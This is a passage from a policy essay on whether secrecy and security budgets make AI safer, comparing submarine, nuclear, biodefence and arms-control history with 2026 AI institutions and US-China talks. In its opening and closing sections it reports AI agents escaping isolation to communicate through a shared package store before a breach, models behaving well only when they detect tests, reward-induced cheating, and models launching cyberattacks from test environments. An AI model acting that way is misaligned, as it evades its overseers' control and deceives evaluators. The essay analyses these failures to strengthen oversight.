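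More openness would not necessarily have prevented the breach, because OpenAI, like the company running Davis-Besse, already had a warning and did not change enough in response. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents had gained full control of the package store by 26 June, and their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, replaced the store with a fresh copy on 6 July and approved new experiments the next day. By 8 July agents were again using the store to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the same failure to act in time.

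### Sharing the lesson without the recipe

Engineers can often learn what they need about a fault without seeing the most dangerous details.

| Finding | What other developers need to know | What could stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Supposedly isolated agents can communicate | What kind of shared service they used, and how to separate them | How to break into a particular server that its owner has not fixed |
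| A model behaves well only when it detects a test | What gave the test away, and how testers noticed | Questions reserved for future tests |
| A model can help make a biological weapon | That it can, and how sure the testers are | The weapon's design and the correct answers |
| A training method taught a model to cheat | Which reward encouraged cheating | Unrelated details of how the company trains its models |

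The hardest cases involve information that developers urgently need but attackers could also use, such as a method that would remove the safeguards from every model. Software engineers handle similar problems by telling the maker about a fault first and publishing it later, often after 90 days. That gives the maker time to fix the fault and a reason not to ignore it. This works less well for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

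An agency that wants to exploit a fault should not be the only one to decide whether to reveal it. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years because the flaw was useful for spying. After the agency learned that somebody had stolen its tool for exploiting it, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. Two months later, attackers used the stolen tool to spread the WannaCry virus, which disrupted British hospitals. An earlier warning would have given victims more time to install the fix, though it would not have saved everyone, since many had still not installed it when the attack came. American agencies have a joint process for deciding when to reveal such flaws, and AI faults would need a similar process that included civilian safety officials.

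Other rules could require developers to share more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal for companies to record every case of serious misbehaviour and have independent researchers lead or check the investigations of the worst ones. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish records of what their agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. European law already requires developers to report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market, and the model that led the attack was never on the market. Publishing every record could reveal customers' data and working methods of attack, so Delangue's law would need exceptions, and someone outside the company would have to approve them.

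### Evidence that would settle the matter

Historical cases can't show how often secrecy hides a fault. People remember Chernobyl because the reactor exploded, but they may never hear about an accident that a team with security clearances prevented. Some failures may also still be secret.

A controlled test would be more informative. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could study the model's inner workings and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send it questions, and failed. Governments could run a larger test by hiding several faults in a model and comparing the results of a small cleared team with full access and many outside researchers with less access. If the cleared team found nearly everything, the case for admitting outsiders would be weaker. If the two groups found different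 faults, officials would have good reason to use both.

An independent inspector with access to secret files could check whether warnings reach the people who need them. For each serious fault, the inspector would record when the agency found it, when it told other developers and when those developers fixed it. The inspector could publish the average delays, which would reveal almost nothing about the faults. The inspector could also count how many researchers lost a clearance or an assignment in the year after reporting a serious problem, compared with colleagues who had reported nothing. A large difference would give Congress a reason to open the files, though it would not prove retaliation in any single case.

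## Does national-security money make dangerous technology safer?

The US Navy's submarine force is secretive and well funded, and since 1963 it has also been remarkably safe. People who expect security budgets to help with AI can point to it. Their opponents can point to American biodefence after 2001, when the government spent tens of billions of dollars on protection against deadly germs and greatly increased the number of people who handled them. Five questions help to explain why such programmes turn out differently:

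1. What shock came first?
2. How much money followed?
3. Who gained the power to stop unsafe work?
4. Who could check the result?
5. What new hazard arose?

### Submarines after the Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the USS Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear submarine, sank during a deep dive off New England with 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A pipe joint in the engine room probably failed and sprayed salt water on electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. The crew tried to surface by blowing air into the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air froze and blocked the pipes.

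The Thresher had about 3,000 joints of the suspect kind. During its last shipyard visit, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. The Thresher went to sea even though 14 per cent of the tested joints were substandard, which implied more than 400 weak joints in the whole submarine.

That June the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that changed what a submarine needs before it may dive without restrictions. Officials can certify a submarine only if records show that its design, materials, construction and testing all meet the rules. A weld without a recorded test doesn't count, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Anyone who later opens a certified system, even to replace a valve, has to document the work and sign for it.

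Three separate offices share control. Programme managers look after cost and schedule. Engineers in a second office set the technical standards, and only they can approve an exception, so a manager who is running late can't waive a rule to catch up. A safety office audits the ships, the shipyards and the Navy's own headquarters. Before sea trials, the certifying official has to resolve any dissenting opinions.

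Sullivan counts sixteen submarines that the Navy lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. In the next forty years it lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men. The Scorpion had no certificate from SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme, because the Navy had postponed some of the submarine's safety work to get it back to sea sooner. Sullivan thinks SUBSAFE would not have saved it, though experts still dispute why it sank. Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired the programme's oversight committee, says no certified submarine sank in the programme's first fifty years.

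The Navy's comparison exaggerates the programme's effect, because early submarines were far more dangerous than those of the 1960s. Only three American submarines sank at sea between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE: the Cochino after a battery explosion, the Stickleback after a collision, and the Thresher. At that rate, about one every six years, the Navy would have expected to lose about seven more by 2003. If losses happen at random at a constant rate, the chance of losing no more than one was about 1 per cent. But SUBSAFE exists only because the Thresher sank, so counting that loss makes the earlier record look unusually bad. Excluding the Thresher raises the chance to about 6 per cent. The figures still suggest a real improvement, but they are weaker evidence than the Navy's count implies.

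SUBSAFE's cost is hard to determine because its rules are part of ordinary shipbuilding contracts. The programme is meant only to keep water out of the submarine and to bring the crew back to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with weapons, the reactor and fire. In 2012 a shipyard worker set fire to the USS Miami, and the Navy retired the submarine because repairs would have cost too much.

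SUBSAFE also weakened once people got used to success. In 1985 the Navy set up an independent safety office, whose audits found problems that helped prompt a senior review. The review found that staff had begun to treat the standards as goals instead of requirements. The system also depended on honest records. For about thirty years, a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington state falsified strength tests on steel for Navy submarines, and pleaded guilty in 2021.

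Secrecy did not prevent the Navy from learning. Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?* records that the court of inquiry heard 120 witnesses, mostly behind closed doors, and filled twelve secret volumes. A congressional committee held its own hearings, some in secret. The Navy began releasing most of the inquiry's records only in 2020, after a retired submarine captain sued. But the people who needed the lesson all worked for the Navy or its contractors, and the Navy's own crews would die if anyone ignored it. Many designers and senior managers also go on sea trials.

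### Locks and safer bombs

The United States put locks on its nuclear weapons without a deadly disaster to prompt it. In 1960, members of Congress toured allied bases in Europe and found American bombs loaded on foreign aircraft, with only one American sentry to stop a pilot from taking off without permission. Engineers at the weapons laboratories then designed a switch, later called a *permissive action link*, that keeps a weapon disabled until it receives the right code. Some officers feared the switches would fail in wartime, but President Kennedy ordered them for weapons in Europe in June 1962.

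The armed forces were slower to accept locks on weapons that only Americans controlled. The Navy relied on crew procedures for its submarine missiles until 1997, when it added a lock that needs a code from outside the submarine. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, claimed that the Air Force had for years set the launch code on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force denied this. Outsiders could not find out who was right while the codes were in use.

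Locks do little to prevent a bomb from detonating in a plane crash. In January 1966, a B-52 bomber collided with a tanker over Palomares, Spain, and dropped four hydrogen bombs. Two years later, another B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland. None of the bombs produced a nuclear explosion, but the conventional explosives in two of the Palomares bombs and all four of the Thule bombs went off and scattered plutonium. Soon after Thule, the Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air, which probably reduced the danger more than any redesign in the following decade.

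In 1968 the Pentagon also adopted numerical limits of the kind that Khlaaf and West find missing for AI. In an accident, a weapon should have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion. To meet this limit, engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of a weapon's non-nuclear parts, sealed the firing circuit behind a barrier and put a switch at the only entrance. The switch lets power through only after receiving one unusual pattern of signals, which crossed wires in a crash are very unlikely to produce. They also designed an essential part of the circuit to fail in a fire before the heat could destroy the barrier or the switch. Other engineers developed an explosive that is much less likely to go off in a crash and scatter plutonium.

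Installing these safety features took decades. The first bomb with the new electrical design entered service in 1977. In 1990 a panel of three physicists led by Sidney Drell told Congress that only a little over half of American weapons had that design, and that about a quarter had the safer explosive. The Navy had chosen the older explosive for its newest missile warhead because the safer kind was heavier. Lack of money does not explain the delay. *Atomic Audit* (1998), edited by Stephen Schwartz, estimates that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, in 1996 dollars.

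Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013) describes the Air Force's resistance to making nuclear weapons safer. From the mid-1970s, the Sandia engineer Robert Peurifoy and his colleagues warned that older bombs on bombers waiting beside runways might explode in a fire, but Air Force officials preferred to spend the money on new weapons. In September 1980, a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons burned for about three hours in North Dakota, and a strong wind happened to blow the flames away from them. Unlike Oppenheimer, Peurifoy kept his clearance, and he later became a vice-president of Sandia, but he had no authority to take a bomb out of service. In 1990, after pressure from Congress and the laboratories, the defense secretary removed the most worrying missile from bombers on alert.

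No American nuclear weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, so accident records can't show how much the new designs helped, though the engineering case for them is strong. But the budget that paid for safer weapons also expanded the American stockpile, from about 18,600 weapons in 1960 to more than 31,000 in 1967, which created many more chances for an accident.

### Paying to secure a former enemy's weapons

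The Soviet Union began to break up after a failed coup in August 1991, and its nuclear weapons were soon spread across four countries. American legislators feared that someone would sell a warhead or hire the scientists who knew how to make one. A first plan to help with a billion dollars from the defence budget collapsed because many of them saw it as foreign aid. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar then won funding for a smaller plan by presenting it as a way to defend the United States. The Senate passed it by 86 votes to 8.

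The Pentagon could spend up to $400 million in the first year, roughly 0.14 per cent of the American defence budget, and Congress generally provided about that much in later years. By 2013 the Pentagon counted more than 7,600 warheads deactivated and more than 900 intercontinental missiles destroyed. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up all of theirs. In 1994 an American team also flew about 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from a poorly guarded site in Kazakhstan to Oak Ridge. The programme wasn't responsible for all of these reductions, since treaties already required Russia to scrap many of the missiles.

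The effect on scientists is harder to measure. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber (2005, *International Security*) surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as Iran or North Korea. Those with Western grants were less likely to say so, even after the researchers allowed for other differences. But scientists willing to work with the West may have been less tempted by Iran in the first place. The money also didn't always reach weapons experts. In a separate Energy Department programme, congressional auditors found that more than half of the about 6,450 scientists paid by the projects they examined had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction.

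American officials couldn't order a Russian laboratory to stop unsafe work, but they could withhold payment and inspect what they had bought. Even so, the Pentagon spent nearly $100 million on a plant to destroy rocket fuel before it learned that Russia had used the fuel to launch satellites. Critics also worried that Russia would put the money it saved into new weapons. On balance the programme was a bargain, because most of the money went directly towards removing something dangerous, and inspectors could count the missiles before and after they were dismantled.

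### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from well under $1 billion in 2001 to more than $4 billion the next year. Spending over the following decade totalled more than $60 billion, according to the Center for Biosecurity at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center.

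Much of the new research concerned germs that a terrorist might use but that rarely made Americans ill. In March 2005, *Science* published an open letter of protest from 758 microbiologists to the head of the National Institutes of Health. They compared grants from 1996 to 2000 with those from 2001 to January 2005. Grants for work on anthrax, plague and a few other potential weapons had increased about fifteenfold, while grants for other disease-causing microbes had fallen by 27 per cent. Officials replied that the biodefence money was additional and that Congress would not have given it to other microbiologists. If they were right, the money did not reduce funding for ordinary research, but it may still have drawn scientists away from more common diseases.

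The number of American laboratories registered to handle dangerous germs at the second-highest safety level also grew, from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008, according to congressional auditors. No federal agency was responsible for tracking all such laboratories, including those that didn't have to register, so nobody could say whether the country had more than it needed.

In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at an army laboratory, had sent the letters. He died by suicide before prosecutors could charge him. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the laboratory evidence in 2011. It found that the spores in the letters were consistent with a flask Ivins kept, but that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where they came from. The FBI said it had also relied on other evidence. If the FBI was right, the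 attack came from inside the biodefence programme, and the government had responded to it by giving many more people the kind of access Ivins had.

Regulators could stop unsafe work. In 2007 they suspended research on the most dangerous germs at Texas A&M University because it had failed to report that a worker had caught brucellosis. But a small watchdog group, not the regulators, had discovered this by obtaining the university's records under a Texas open-records law. Without such a check, a fault at a military laboratory in Utah lasted more than ten years. The laboratory sent out anthrax samples that it believed were dead, and in 2015 the Pentagon found that live spores had reached nearly 200 laboratories.

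The spending also had benefits. The government paid to develop a safer smallpox vaccine for use after an attack, and doctors gave it to people during the 2022 mpox outbreak. So the programme prepared the country better for an epidemic, but it also made it easier for one to start in a laboratory. Nobody has good enough figures to say which effect was larger.

### Treating AIDS as a security threat

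The political scientist Stefan Elbe weighed a similar bargain in *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?* (2006). In January 2000 the United Nations Security Council debated AIDS in Africa, the first time it had discussed a disease as a threat to peace and security. Supporters hoped that treating AIDS as a security threat would persuade governments to spend more on it. It could also help poor countries get cheaper drugs, since international trade rules allow exceptions to patents for national security.

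Elbe thought these benefits were important but saw two dangers. Governments might hand the response to soldiers and intelligence officials, who could override the rights of people with HIV. They might also spend first on the armed forces and the political elite, and leave the poorest patients until last. Treating infected people as a threat would also worsen the stigma, which would discourage people from getting tested. Elbe did not reject the security argument altogether, but he wanted people who used it to know these risks and to present AIDS as a health and development problem as well.

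The argument that AIDS threatened security may have helped to raise money for treatment without giving soldiers or spies control over how health workers spent it. In 2003 President Bush announced a $15 billion American programme against AIDS, although religious and humanitarian groups had also campaigned for it. Civilian health workers delivered most of the treatment.

### The safety institutes change their names

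Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in late 2023, and both dropped the word "safety" in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. The government said the institute would focus on serious dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American institute became CAISI, the civilian testing body that the White House order of June 2026 gave only a consultative role. By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

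| | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Money before the 2025 change | £100 million to start in 2023 | About $10 million for 2024 |
| Money since | About £66 million a year | About $10 million for 2026, with $27 million requested for 2027 |
| Staff | From about 30 technical researchers in spring 2024 to more than 100 | 34 extra posts requested for 2027, but no permanent director since July 2026 |
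| Published research | Continues, including work on keeping AI under human control | Had stopped by August 2026 |
| Legal power to halt a model | None | None |

In Britain the change seems to have affected the institute's work less than its critics feared. It dropped research on bias, but in July 2025 it launched a £15 million international fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It still depends on companies to let it test their models. Its work also creates a new hazard, because testers have to provoke a model's most dangerous behaviour to measure it. Leicht reports that Anthropic's models have launched cyberattacks from inside the institute's test environments.

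The American centre changed more. In late 2024, under its original name, it published the results of tests that it and its British counterpart had run on Anthropic and OpenAI models before their release. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In March, its parent agency, NIST (2026), listed the centre's priorities, which included spreading the use of American AI, tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries.

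Leicht described CAISI's return to influence as proof that officials worried about security will still call on a civilian body if it is good enough. Its position looked much weaker by November. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had been asking why since August. In April the government had hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST took over temporarily.

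The administration also planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Two former officials told AP that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think closer ties could bring the centre more attention and money. But an official who reports to the White House may find it harder to publish a bad result about a company the president wants to help, and the centre no longer publishes results that would let outsiders notice if this happened.

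Neither name change brought the kind of budget governments usually give to national security. AP puts CAISSI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute receives. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million and considers even that too small for the job. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding.

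### $27 million and $58.5 billion

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* proposes raising the centre's budget from $11 million to $27 million. Of the extra $16 million, $11 million would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models and $5 million for research and published evaluations. The request covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats and Chinese models, but it doesn't mention systems that escape their developers' control. NIST aims to publish eight test reports in 2027 with the increase and four without it.

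The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) includes $58.5 billion for AI and for a network to connect the armed forces' sensors and weapons. That is about $2,170 for every dollar requested for CAISI.

The ratio depends heavily on the roughly $46 billion that the Pentagon requested for what it calls a "sovereign AI Arsenal". According to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), this would pay for government-owned computing, regional data centres and portable computers for troops over several years. The Pentagon assumed that Congress would provide the money through a separate law. Without it, the ratio falls to about 460 to 1. CAISI's figure is also uncertain, since *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives its planned total as $28 million.

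Even an exact ratio couldn't show whether military AI would be unsafe, because data centres cost much more than tests and one good test can reveal a fault in every copy of a model. Some of the Pentagon's money will pay for testing, but the request doesn't list an amount for it. Companies also spend their own money on safety. A tester's authority matters too, since one with $27 million and the power to refuse a release could achieve more than one with $1 billion and no such power. It would be more useful to know what share of each military AI programme's budget pays for testing, and how often a failed test has delayed a programme.

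The ratio does show what the government planned to buy. A large security budget for AI in 2027 would go mostly to computing capacity, as the nuclear budgets of the 1960s went mostly to weapons. The closest parallel to Nunn–Lugar would be spending to remove a hazard, for example by fixing the electricity companies' software before an AI agent could exploit it.

### What the safer programmes had in common

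| Programme | First shock | Money | Who could stop unsafe work | Who could check | New hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE | Loss of the Thresher | Part of ordinary ship contracts | Certifying officials, and independent engineers with the final say on technical rules | Navy auditors, and Congress partly in secret | Complacency and false records |
| Nuclear weapon safety | An inspection in Europe, then two crashes | Part of a budget of trillions | The president and the defense secretary | Cleared experts, often years later | Many more weapons |
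| Nunn–Lugar | The Soviet collapse | About $400 million a year | American officials, by withholding payment | American inspectors and congressional auditors | Savings that Russia could spend on weapons |
| Biodefence | The anthrax letters | Over $60 billion in a decade | Federal regulators, at registered laboratories | Auditors and outside watchdogs | Many more people with access to germs |

The amount of money does not explain which programmes made people safer. SUBSAFE was not known for a large budget, and Nunn–Lugar cost a small fraction of what biodefence did. The Soviet navy, like the American one, had a powerful rival, a large budget and strict secrecy, but it lost the submarines K-8 in 1970, K-219 in 1986 and Komsomolets in 1989, and Russia lost the Kursk in 2000. Four American programmes can't establish a general law, and historians could have chosen others, but these four suggest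 what to look for in an AI programme.

The power to refuse matters most when held by someone who isn't responsible for the schedule. SUBSAFE's engineers had that power, whereas Peurifoy could only write memos to an air force that wanted its bombers ready. After an AI disaster, Congress could create such a power within weeks, and several of the bills before it in 2026 would do so. Giving it to the agency that wants to use the model would put that agency in the Air Force's position. It would be better to let a civilian office, or at least a separate office within the defence department, block the release of a model and approve any exception in writing.

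Safety officials also need to be able to test for the failure they want to prevent. A shipyard can pressurize a pipe to see whether it leaks. Nobody has an equally reliable test for whether an AI system will disobey in a situation its developers never imagined, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Officials who certified a model as "safe" would therefore be claiming more than anyone could check.

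Engineers could follow SUBSAFE's example and certify only that a model can't get out of its test environment and that its operators can shut it down. That promise is narrower than certifying the model's good behaviour, but engineers could keep it. They would list every shared service the model could reach, require a test record for each barrier, and repeat the tests whenever someone changed one. Under such a rule, the package store that OpenAI's agents used to communicate before the Hugging Face breach would have needed its own test record, and OpenAI would have needed a new one before resuming experiments with the replacement. The rule wouldn't help with a model that thousands of customers already had, and engineers would have to keep it up to date. The Navy changed its submarine safety criterion 37 times in eleven years, even though ship designs changed much more slowly than AI does.

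The next requirement is a check by someone with no stake in a good result. Congressional auditors exposed the wasted money in Nunn–Lugar, and a watchdog group discovered the infection at Texas A&M. The submarines did well with much less outside scrutiny, but the Navy was protecting its own crews. An AI laboratory's mistakes are more likely to hurt strangers, as Hugging Face discovered, so its managers have less reason to find them. A secret AI programme would probably take more care with systems that could kill its own soldiers than with those whose failures would hurt civilians.

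An AI programme set up after a disaster would almost certainly have plenty of money and might well have the power to stop dangerous work. Outside checks are less likely, given that CAISI stopped publishing before any disaster. A reliable test of how a model will behave may not exist in time, whatever the budget. On present evidence, security money would probably help protect models against theft and strengthen the barriers around them, where engineers know how to measure success. It would probably do much less to make the models themselves trustworthy.

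Exceptions to safety rules would be the hardest part to control. The Navy sent the Scorpion back to sea with its safety work unfinished because it needed submarines to follow the Soviet fleet. After an AI attack, commanders would have a similar reason to ask for the newest model before anyone had finished testing it.

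## Does a security framing end talks between rival powers?

A country that made its own AI very safe could still be harmed by a rival's mistake, so after a disaster its government would have a reason to negotiate. Critics of national securitization expect fear of the rival to hinder the talks. Their main historical example is the attempt to control atomic energy, which began within months of Hiroshima.

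### Who would disarm first?

In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly created a commission on atomic energy in its first resolution, with Soviet support. American officials then had to decide what to propose. Dean Acheson of the State Department chaired a committee, but five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, did most of the work. One of the five, Oppenheimer, taught the others the physics.

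The consultants decided that inspection alone would fail, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and an inspector would have to guess what the owner intended. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, which the State Department released in March, proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries would keep only safer work, such as producing isotopes for hospitals. An inspector who found a national enrichment plant would not have to judge the owner's intent, because only the authority could lawfully run one. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that if a country seized those on its soil, others would still be able to make bombs.

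The report included no penalties for a country that broke the rules. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan, and Baruch insisted on adding them. In June he told the commission that punishment should be swift and that no great power should be able to escape it with a Security Council veto. Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only once the controls were working.

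Soviet officials expected to lose most votes at the United Nations, where American allies had a large majority. Without the veto, those allies could have authorised a war against the Soviet Union. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing Baruch's order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and they would keep the veto.

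Each plan required the other side to take the risk first. Baruch's plan would have had the Soviet Union open its territory and give up bomb research while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have had the Americans destroy their stock, then about nine bombs, before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until the rest of the world could not arm. That month American forces exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

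At the end of December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. Delegates kept meeting until 1948, long after any chance of agreement had gone.

Historians disagree about whether a better offer could have succeeded. Some blame Baruch for making a demand about the veto that Moscow was bound to refuse. Barton Bernstein argued in a 1974 article that neither government would take the risks the other required. David Holloway shows in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and doubts that American policy could have stopped it. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), give more weight to the exposure of Soviet atomic spies in Canada early in 1946,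 which made it hard for Truman to offer Moscow anything on trust.

Holloway's view is the most persuasive, because even the milder Acheson–Lilienthal version would have let foreigners run mines and factories inside a very secretive dictatorship. Nobody can be sure, since the United States never formally offered that version. The dates support Sears's theory on one point, because both governments feared each other before the talks failed, so scholars have not simply inferred that fear from the failure. But the dates can't show whether fear mattered more than the bomb's military value.

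### A treaty without inspectors

National-security officials helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1969 President Nixon's National Security Council reviewed American policy on chemical and biological weapons. The subject had become embarrassing the year before, when thousands of sheep died near an army site in Utah that was testing nerve agent.

Most of the arguments for giving up biological weapons concerned the national interest. Germs act slowly and unpredictably in battle, and the United States could deter a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Germs are also cheap, so a poor country that learned to use them could threaten a rich one. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, pressed this last point on Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. In November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. Unlike nuclear non-proliferation,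 the decision restrained the United States itself, but the sacrifice was fairly small because the armed forces had little use for germs.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any action. American officials accepted this weakness partly because they thought cheating would gain a country little.

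Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly expanded their weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, neither side could easily reassure the other.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials publicly questioned this the following year, but the biologist Matthew Meselson at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible. Meselson's team then went to the city, mapped where the victims had been, and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

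Sverdlovsk was a recoverable disaster, and it made co-operation harder. Soviet officials couldn't explain the accident honestly without admitting they had broken the treaty, so the Americans learned little except that they had reason to be suspicious. An AI disaster could have the same effect if it began in a secret military system, especially one the government had promised not to build.

Negotiators spent years trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and might expose the secrets of American biodefence laboratories and companies. The national-security reasoning that had helped to create the treaty therefore also helped to keep it weak.

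### Fallout on a fishing boat

On 1 March 1954 the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in a test called Castle Bravo. Its designers expected an explosion of about six megatons, but they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave, and the bomb produced fifteen. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, outside the danger zone the Americans had announced. All 23 of its crew fell ill, and the radio operator died in September.

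Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, privately suggested that the boat was a Soviet spy ship. If that explanation had prevailed, the accident would have become another Cold War episode. But the boat had carried the ash home, and Japanese scientists analysed it and published their findings. Inspectors in Japanese ports soon began destroying contaminated tuna. By August 1955 more than 30 million people in Japan, about a third of the population, had signed petitions against nuclear weapons. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing within weeks of the accident, and scientists elsewhere began to measure fallout in milk and in children's teeth.

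The powers then took nine years to agree. They stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and that October exploded the largest bomb in history. Negotiators had also failed to agree on how to police underground tests, which seismologists could confuse with earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. In 1963, some months after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, they banned all tests except underground ones. Each side could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from outside the other's borders, so neither had to admit inspectors.

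The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty on condition that the United States kept up a vigorous programme of underground tests, funded its weapons laboratories well and stayed ready to resume testing in the air. Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The United States conducted more tests after 1963 than it had before. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

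The Castle Bravo accident contributed to the test ban, though the Cuban missile crisis was a more immediate push. The accident created a danger that citizens of both blocs could understand and that scientists could measure without a security clearance. The campaign it started was still active when the two leaders wanted an agreement.

### Was ozone a security case?

Futerman counts the ozone agreements as a partial success for humanity securitization. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and they later agreed to phase them out completely. Every country eventually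 joined the protocol.

Ozone loss was a global danger, and both Cold War rivals signed the Montreal Protocol, but hardly anyone asked for extraordinary measures. Environment officials and diplomats wrote the treaty, legislatures ratified it in the usual way, and companies had years to change their products. British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, but Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the Montreal talks were not based on the hole, because nobody had yet proved its cause.

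This was ordinary regulation by the Copenhagen School's definition, and it worked. The costs were modest, since chemical companies could make substitutes and expected to sell them. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and after 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Negotiators also made allowances for difficult cases, letting the Soviet Union finish factories already in its five-year plan and at first only freezing the use of halons, the related gases that put out fires in tanks and aircraft.

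If ozone is not counted as a security case, the evidence that appeals to humanity's survival can overcome rivalry is weaker. Ozone then supports Futerman's other suggestion, that governments can sometimes limit a shared danger by ordinary means, though CFCs, unlike AI, had little military value.

### The talks of 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the first two meetings produced new bodies for trade and investment and an agreement to communicate better about AI risks.

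AI entered US-China relations through economic officials. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first talks took place in September as part of the regular trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the AI talks, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. At the end of the Washington summit, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for discussing AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints their statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

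The next day, Trump played down what he had agreed to, saying, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later he said he did not want to govern AI with Xi because it would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). That same day a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing was willing to keep talking (Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

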